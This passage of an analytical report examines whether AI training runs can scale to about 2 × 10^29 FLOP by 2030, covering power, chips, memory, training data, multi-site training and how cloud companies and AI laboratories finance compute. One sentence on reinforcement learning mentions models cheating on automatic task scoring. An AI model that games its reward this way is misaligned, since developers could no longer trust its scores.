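| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | batches of 60 million tokens or more | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

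Epoch AI considered these limits together and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible. It expected power to run short first and chips second, and mostly left aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the servers, network and cooling brings that to 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, training in FP8 to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

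The same inputs can be worked forwards from the power supply:

- An H100 does 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8 on 1,700 watts, or 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt.
- Chips four times as efficient would do 4.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt.
- Six gigawatts would then give a peak of 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 28,000 exaflops.
- At 40 per cent utilisation, which is what Llama's figures imply, the machine would achieve 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s.
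- Over 216 days, three times Llama's 72, it would do about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

The efficiency assumption has held up so far. Colossus 2 had about 1,030 H100-equivalents per megawatt in June 2026, assuming cooling and other losses add 14 per cent to the power its computing hardware uses. That is 1.75 times the figure for Llama's cluster, compared with about 1.6 times after two years at the study's rate of improvement.

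Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 GW.

AI's electricity use has grown faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold by the start of 2026 would draw more than 10 GW, not counting servers and buildings. Including those multiplies the figure by 1.7 for Blackwell systems and 2.4 for the H100 cluster above. Customs records analysed for Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. American AI data centres would therefore need roughly 12 to 17 GW to run all their chips, about half of what the study expected for 2030.

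### Getting the power to one place

Six gigawatts is a small part of the 1,200 GW of US generating capacity, but it is a lot for one site. Aluminium smelters, among the largest industrial users of electricity, need only about one gigawatt. The grid is also slow to expand. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that new American power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, that new transmission lines took about ten years and that transformers could take two years to arrive.

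A developer can avoid much of this by generating power on site, as SpaceXAI does with gas turbines for Colossus 2, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. A developer can also buy the output of an existing plant next door, but this can lead to disputes. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, and two utilities tried to limit it to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs.

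The largest plan of this kind is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* reports that the campus will grow to about 8 GW over five years and that Japan's trade deal with the United States will fund 9.2 GW of gas generation there. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) puts the first phase at 4.25 GW, while *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala) gives 5 GW for the first phase and 10 GW for the campus, probably because the two accounts count power differently.

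On either count, the first phase would use about twice the power of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest in Epoch AI's list of planned sites. The complete campus would exceed 5 GW, the upper end for one location in the 2024 study, but perhaps not until after 2030. NVIDIA has guaranteed part of the buildings' value, and each guarantee takes effect when its building is ready. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports from company filings that NVIDIA expects the first guarantee to take effect in its financial year starting 31 January 2028.

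The Ohio plant also looks expensive. At $33 billion for 9.2 GW, it costs $3.6 billion per gigawatt, four times the study's estimate for a gas plant without carbon capture, although the total may include other work on the site. Even at that price, the plant adds only about 8 per cent to the cost of a data centre, which is around $44 billion per gigawatt, so developers can afford to overpay for electricity if that gets their chips running sooner.

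Construction itself is fairly quick. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, and smaller ones can be built much faster. CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center* reports that one developer expects to complete a 60 MW site in under eight months by making much of it in a factory. Reaching 6 GW would take a hundred sites of that size.

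Local opposition is harder to plan for. In a poll of 1,000 likely Ohio voters, 75 per cent said they would oppose a data centre in their own community, WCPO reports. Conserve Ohio, a statewide group, wants to limit data centres to 25 MW, and the Pike County campus would be 320 times that size. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for data centres to pay for their own power and not pass infrastructure costs on to residents, according to BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center*.

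Requiring developers to pay for their own power adds modestly to their costs, and SB Energy has already agreed to pay for its own in Ohio. But a 25 MW limit would rule out large sites altogether. People living near the Ohio site also object to the emissions from burning gas, so on-site plants don't remove the opposition.

### Training one model at several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, as each of Andromeda's computers did. After each batch of examples, the sites exchange their gradients and add them up so that every copy makes the same update. The much heavier traffic between chips that share a layer stays inside each site.

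The distance between data centres matters little. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining the main American data centres. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop and each exchange of data needs two rounds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens, which GPT-4 is rumoured to have used, the run could process 1.4 × 10^16 tokens.

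Turning tokens into FLOP requires a rule for the size of the model. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, and under a rule known as Chinchilla scaling a model should see about 20 tokens for every parameter. So

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

For 1.4 × 10^16 tokens this gives about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the size of run in question.

The volume of data is a tighter limit. A model with 16 trillion parameters has 16 trillion gradients, or 128 terabits at eight bits each. In the usual method, ring all-reduce, each site passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbour. One trip round the ring adds them up and another distributes the totals, so each link carries about 256 terabits per batch. A leading network switch of 2024 handled 51.2 terabits a second, so it would take five seconds to transfer that much. At that pace a 300-day run could reach only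 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

More network equipment would solve most of the bandwidth problem. Epoch AI estimated that 8 to 32 switches per link, each several times faster than 2024 models, would provide 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030. That would allow training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and the equipment would cost little compared with the chips.

Developers can also reduce the amount of data sites exchange. Using fewer bits per gradient shrinks each exchange, and larger batches mean fewer exchanges for the same number of tokens. Sites can also work through many batches separately and then exchange only the combined change to the model's weights. Exchanging after every hundred batches instead of after every one would cut traffic a hundredfold. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same compute.

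Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra at several data centres, although it is unclear how far apart they were. OpenAI reportedly also used several data centres to train GPT-4.5. Neither run came close to 6 GW, so the case for training at that scale across a continent still depends on calculations like these.

### Chips, packaging and memory

AI chips need logic dies (which do the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and any of these can run short. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

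In 2024 Epoch AI expected the number of AI chip dies to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, and new chips to become 44 per cent faster each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power produced grows 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. In the median case, one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, five times what a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need.

Sales since then have been in the upper half of that range. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also reflect a pause between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end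 of its quarter in July.

The total stock of AI compute has grown a little faster than sales, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by an earlier Epoch AI estimate and threefold in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the 2023 surge will account for a shrinking share of the total, and growth in the stock will slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

At that rate, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would become about 590 million by January 2030. The study assumed that one training run could use 26 per cent of the world's chips. That share would be about 150 million H100-equivalents, roughly 50 per cent more than the study's median estimate.

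The component in shortest supply has changed. Packaging held back production from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four largest American designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) were using nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded quickly:

| End of year | Packaging capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
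| 2026 (projected) | 120,000 to 140,000 |

The figures up to 2025 are industry estimates collected by Epoch AI. The 2026 projection comes from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, which forecasts that the gap between packaging supply and demand will narrow from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent during the year. On these figures, capacity has nearly doubled each year since 2024, at the top of the range Epoch AI had assumed for growth in chip production.

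Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025. New American export controls had closed the Chinese market, which freed some supply, but newer chips carry much more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200. By the second half of the year, the four chip designers were using nearly all available high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI, and prices jumped in early 2026. All three memory makers are effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and the shortage is expected to last through 2027.

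Logic dies were easier to get. The same production lines make chips for phones and computers, and the four designers took only 11 or 12 per cent of advanced logic output in 2025, so they could outbid other buyers without waiting for new factories. This should get harder as AI's share of output rises. Rubin needs TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

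### Delays between chips

Adding chips cannot shorten a training run indefinitely. Training processes a model's layers one at a time, forwards and then backwards. Each layer requires eight matrix multiplications in sequence, four in each direction. On a server with eight A100s, one multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds to compute and another 9.2 to share among the chips, so a layer needs about 110 microseconds per batch. Larger batches spread this delay over more tokens, but beyond a certain size, extra examples add little to what the model learns from each batch.

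Processing delays limit the size of a training run, but this limit is unlikely to matter before 2030. Epoch AI calculated that, with batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. Chinchilla scaling would give it 14 quadrillion tokens of training data, or about 230 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for around 840 layers with a delay of 120 microseconds each. The run would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP. On a very large machine, each layer must also be split between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP, still 35 times the run expected for 2030.

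### Is there enough to learn from?

The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed. The supply could be as low as 100 trillion tokens if only existing collections are counted, or as high as 3,000 trillion if private data is included. By the formula above, 500 trillion tokens would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the size expected for 2030.

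Training compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so fivefold annual growth in compute needs only about 2.2 times as much text each year. A developer that used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would use up 500 trillion around the end of 2028. The web will probably grow by only about 50 per cent by 2030. Copyright could remove some of the best material, such as books and newspapers, although AI companies have already licensed work from several publishers.

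Images and video could roughly double the stock of training data. The internet holds about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video, or about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second of video. That conversion rate is little more than a guess, since plausible values run from 2 to 290 tokens per image. It is also unclear how much this data would help a model to write or reason.

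Models can also write training data for other models. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with computer code that must pass tests. Epoch AI estimated the cost for a new model trained with ten times the compute of the model that writes its data:

- Producing a token normally takes about two FLOP per parameter of the older model.
- Making that model reason step by step costs ten times as much, or 20 FLOP per parameter, and improves its output about as much as ten times more training compute would.
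- The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and training takes six FLOP for each of them, which comes to 19 FLOP per parameter of the older model.

Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as the training, doubling the total. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network. Language models that learn mostly from other models risk accumulating errors, a problem known as model collapse. In 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for pretraining a frontier model.

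Reinforcement learning can provide a lot of training without new text from the web, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. A developer writes the task together with an automatic way of scoring the attempts, and the pair is called an RL environment. A simple example is a faulty program with tests that a correct repair must pass. The scarce input becomes varied tasks whose scoring a model can't cheat. Developers' shift towards reinforcement learning since late 2024 has probably also delayed the point at which they run out of new text, because it let OpenAI build GPT-5 with less pretraining than GPT-4.5.

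### Which limit comes first?

Memory is the main limit now, and Epoch AI's 2024 ranking, which put power ahead of chips as a constraint, looks wrong for the years up to 2027. Developers have found ways to get power quickly, while memory makers are sold out. Installed chips also seem to get electricity without long delays. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 this was down to weeks, according to Epoch AI. But CoreWeave is only one company, and others may have chips waiting for a grid connection.

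Power could become the main limit around 2029. If installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, the electricity needed grows 1.8-fold a year. American AI data centres would need more than 100 GW in 2029, up from 12–17 GW at the start of 2026. Epoch AI thought that going beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort. The United States would have to add 55–80 GW for AI in 2029, compared with an average of 25 GW a year during its boom in gas power plant construction from 2000 to 2010.

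None of the supplies has grown as fast as the compute used in single training runs:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5x |
| Computing power of the largest site | 3.3x |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x |
| Electrical power of the largest site | 2.3x |
| Packaging capacity, 2025 and 2026 | about 1.9x |

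Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for some years by taking a larger share of it. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from GPT-4, a run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2028. It would need about 20 million H100-equivalents for nearly five months in FP8, which would be a tenth of the world's chips if the supply keeps growing at its current rate. That share would double every year, reaching about a fifth by January 2030, more than OpenAI's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025. With fourfold annual growth, the rate in the 2024 study, a run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP about a year later and need about 4 per cent of the world's chips.

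## Can AI companies keep paying for the growth?

AI companies can probably keep paying for the growth until about 2028, but increasingly with borrowed money. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, the supercomputer used for the largest run must cost 2.7 to 3.8 times as much each year. The largest cloud companies are increasing their capital expenditure, which goes mostly on chips and data centres, by only about 70 per cent a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster by renting a rising share of the world's AI chips, but that share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

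### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated this total from company reports and put the four companies' planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion.

His figures imply a total of about $250 billion for 2024. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025), an early forecast that spending has since exceeded, implies about $440 billion for 2025, including Oracle. For later years, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extrapolates the trend, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a higher estimate by Bank of America.

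| Year | Capex | Companies | Share of US output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | four | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | about $440 billion | five | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 2026, company plans | $720–740 billion | four | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 2026, Epoch AI trend | $770 billion | five | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 2027, Epoch AI trend | over $1 trillion | five | 3% | 0.8% |
| 2027, Bank of America | up to $1.16 trillion | largest cloud companies | 3.5% | 0.9% |

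The shares assume US output of $29 trillion in 2024, growing 5 per cent a year, and world output 3.8 times as large. They overstate spending on AI, since IEEE ComSoc attributed only about three quarters of the total to AI, and Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI companies' spending. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet also expects a significant increase. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late.

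### Spending has caught up with cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests anything, and subtracting capex from it leaves free cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle since early 2023, and found operating cash flow growing 23 per cent a year and capex 70 per cent. The trends cross around the third quarter of 2026, when free cash flow would reach zero. Starting the fit at different dates moved the crossing by about a quarter either way.

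The third-quarter accounts suggest that the projection was about right overall and too late for two of the companies:

| Company | 2026 capex plan | When capex would pass cash flow, on trend | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | mid-2026 | –$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | early 2027 | –$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | third quarter of 2027 | –$2.1 billion in the quarter |
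| Microsoft | $170 billion | third quarter of 2028 | positive |

Oracle's free cash flow had already turned negative. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow. However, a European Commission fine and stocks of its own chips for sale also reduced Alphabet's cash. Meta had its first quarter of negative free cash flow in more than ten years.

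These companies still make large profits, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years, so a server bought for $600,000 takes $100,000 a year off its profits. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9 per cent, in the same release as the $42.4 billion outflow. But the full cost is eventually deducted from profits. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose 68 per cent in a year and its operating income fell 37 per cent.

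The difference has to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. The five companies raised $255 billion in 2026 by June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raising unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reported. Meta then began an offering of about $35 billion in ordinary and convertible preferred shares.

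They have also promised to spend much more. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), and Meta has about $825 billion. Some projects barely appear in capex. Meta owns only a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay to lease them from 2028 and 2029.

### How long can the laboratories outgrow the supply?

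OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so their compute depends on how much capacity they can rent from cloud companies. In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the leading laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI compute, so the two companies' compute could still grow faster than the chip supply, but only for a few years.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, a total of 6.1 million. You's estimate of the world's working AI chips is 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation, so the five had about 38 per cent. With a delay of six months, the world total would be 12 million and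 their share just over half. The DeepMind figure is especially uncertain, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 18 per cent. You rounded this to 20 per cent for an illustration in which their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's had, while the world's grows threefold. Their share after t years is then

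share = 20% × (4/3)^t

- It doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years, which You gives as 2.5.
- After five years it is 20% × 4.2 = 84 per cent, which You gives as about 80.
- It reaches 100 per cent after 5.6 years, in the middle of 2031.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the ratio of the two growth rates, and both have changed. The computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. OpenAI's internal forecast, as You describes it, is for "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year and its computing power about 3.4-fold, since chips also become more efficient.

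| Share at the end of 2025 | Laboratories' growth | World growth | Share doubles in | Share reaches 80% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 4x | 3x | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 4x | 2.6x | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 20% | 3.4x | 2.6x | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 38% (all five laboratories) | 4x | 3x | 2.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 38% | 4x | 2.6x | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

If both rates slow together, You's dates hardly change, but counting all five laboratories makes them at least two years earlier. An 80 per cent share is also implausibly high, since Chinese companies, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts all need chips. At You's growth rates, the five laboratories together would reach a 60 per cent ceiling in mid-2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone would reach it in late 2029.

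After that, the laboratories' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. You's statement that fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year is cautious. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, capex has to grow 4 ÷ 1.3, or 3.1-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, about a quarter of US output. Spending on that scale is hard to imagine unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster, which is also You's conclusion.

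If capex kept growing 70 per cent a year instead, the computing power bought each year would grow about 2.2-fold. You does not expect progress to stop at that point. Even flat spending would keep adding chips for years. Laboratories could still train new models on a fixed amount of compute, and they could give a larger share of their chips to the biggest training run.

### Can the laboratories afford the rent?

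AI companies' revenue has grown quickly enough to make their spending look less reckless than it did in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. OpenAI had passed $40 billion, and Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion. Anthropic's figure comes from an unnamed source and includes the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales.

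| | Compute spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, yearly rate | nearly $40 billion | $65 billion (end of July, reported) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion (press reports) | $13 billion (yearly rate, August) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion (planned) | over $40 billion (yearly rate, August) |

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, up from a reported $3 billion or so in the first and about $6 billion in the second. Its compute spending has fallen from 150 per cent of revenue to about 60 per cent, while OpenAI still plans to spend more on compute than it earns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure in court testimony.

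As chips get cheaper, revenue that tripled every year would pay for almost four times as much compute each year. You and Bye doubt that revenue can keep growing this fast. The jump in 2026 may reflect AI coding agents becoming good enough for wide use in late 2025, much as ChatGPT's launch set off fast growth that later slowed. The laboratories' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. You and Bye calculate that tripling every year would bring that revenue to the size of today's world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow unless AI transforms the economy first.

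AI companies are signing contracts on the assumption that growth won't slow soon. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts Anthropic's new commitments at about eight times its reported yearly revenue, although such deals usually run for several years.

### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt to finance it, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

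The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company that exists only for this deal, which buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on the safer loans, up to a reported $29 billion.

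| Loans | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Part of that difference compensates them for being last to recover their money, so Broadcom's promise is worth less than the full 2.75 points.

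Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. NVIDIA is also a supplier using its credit to support a customer's expansion, by guaranteeing part of the value of the buildings at OpenAI's Ohio site.

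Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, which seems right for 2027. But only the $4.5 billion of B loans had no supplier's support, which shows that investors will lend far more against Broadcom's and Google's credit than against Anthropic's. Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At about $35 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost roughly $700 billion, and the suppliers' credit would have to support much of that.

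### Circular financing and the fear of a bubble

Sceptics object to deals in which a supplier gives money or credit to a customer who then buys the supplier's products. The supplier books the sale as revenue, its share price rises, and it can support more customers. These deals can make demand look stronger than it is, and they concentrate risk. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose a major buyer and owe lenders billions of dollars at the same time.

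Cloud companies have similar ties. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of it, and gains on its investments in Anthropic added $9.5 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit in the third quarter of 2025. Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom might buy up to $5 billion of the shares Meta is selling. That is less than 4 per cent of Meta's planned capex for 2026, so circular financing would be much smaller at Meta than it is at Anthropic.

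A second worry is that customers will never pay enough for all this hardware. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) found that the four big cloud companies' revenue grew 16.5 per cent on average in 2025, while their capital expenditure grew 60 per cent. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog article from early 2026, cites an estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of yearly revenue to justify its spending, when it was earning $50 billion to $100 billion. The article compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which an investor borrows to buy a company and loses money if the returns come too late to cover the debt payments.

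Revenue has improved since then. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon's rose 39 per cent. Investors were still unconvinced. Alphabet's shares fell about 11 per cent after the results, and *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell about 7 per cent.

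A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about 22 cents a year for each dollar of capex. At that rate, three quarters of the five companies' capex in 2025 and 2026, about $900 billion, would cost roughly $200 billion a year. That is about as much as the whole market earns, which leaves nothing for salaries or profit, although the same chips also earn money from advertising. AI capex of $750 billion in 2027 would add about $170 billion a year, so revenue has to nearly double by the end of 2027 to keep pace with the cost of the hardware. Revenue has been growing much faster than that, but if growth slowed sharply, the companies could not pay for their equipment out of AI sales.

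Falling inference costs could also make today's chips obsolete before their owners have fully depreciated them, according to the blog article. GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, which suggests that this is not happening so far.

### A state project on the scale of Apollo

Governments could in principle pay for more than investors would. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could train if it spent as large a share of its output on AI as it once did on the Moon landings. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8 per cent of US output, which would be $244 billion a year today. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent.

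They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80 per cent going on hardware. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar in FP16, and later purchases get 1.3 times as much each year:

- Three years of purchases provide 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s in FP16.
- Training in FP8 doubles that to 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s.
- A run of 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation then does 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

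That is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute. Berg and Ho also extrapolated NVIDIA's sales and found that a project that took over the country's AI chips would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At the same utilisation, those chips would do 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, close to Berg and Ho's headline result of 2 × 10^29.

Their power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. They assumed that chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed use 40 per cent of their rated power, but in Epoch AI's later cost model average power use is 71 per cent of rated power. At that rate the project would need about 13 gigawatts, which is more than the Ohio campus will have when complete, and would probably need several sites.

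The four cloud companies now plan to spend about three times the Apollo-scale $244 billion in 2026 alone. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold during 2026 and the United States holds 72 per cent of it, the country will have about 30 million H100-equivalents by January 2027, a year before Berg and Ho's date. A state project would therefore add more through its power to pool competing companies' chips for one model than through its budget. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

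Pooling would also take chips away from the customers whose payments now support the borrowing. Berg and Ho acknowledged that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons for such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. They also acknowledged that developers would need time for trial runs before attempting a model hundreds of times larger than any before it, and more money would do little to shorten that time.

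## What does more training compute buy?

According to the formulas fitted so far, ten times as much pretraining compute lowers a language model's prediction error by about one to three per cent. Small falls in error have come with large gains in what models can do, but researchers can predict the fall in error much better than the gains in ability. Since late 2024, developers have also put more compute into reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning, where the returns are different and less well measured.

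### How scaling laws work

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and 0.14 gives a loss of about 2. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how this average falls as the compute C grows. The usual form is

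L(C) = L0 + A × C^(−a)

L0 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the avoidable loss, and each tenfold increase in compute divides it by 10^a.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a law of this kind to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They left out the floor, though they acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually. They found that loss fell as C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute cut it by 11 per cent. They also found that larger models learned more from each token, and concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should put most of it into model size, making the model about 5.4 times larger and training it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) had 280 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same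 number as the much smaller GPT-3.

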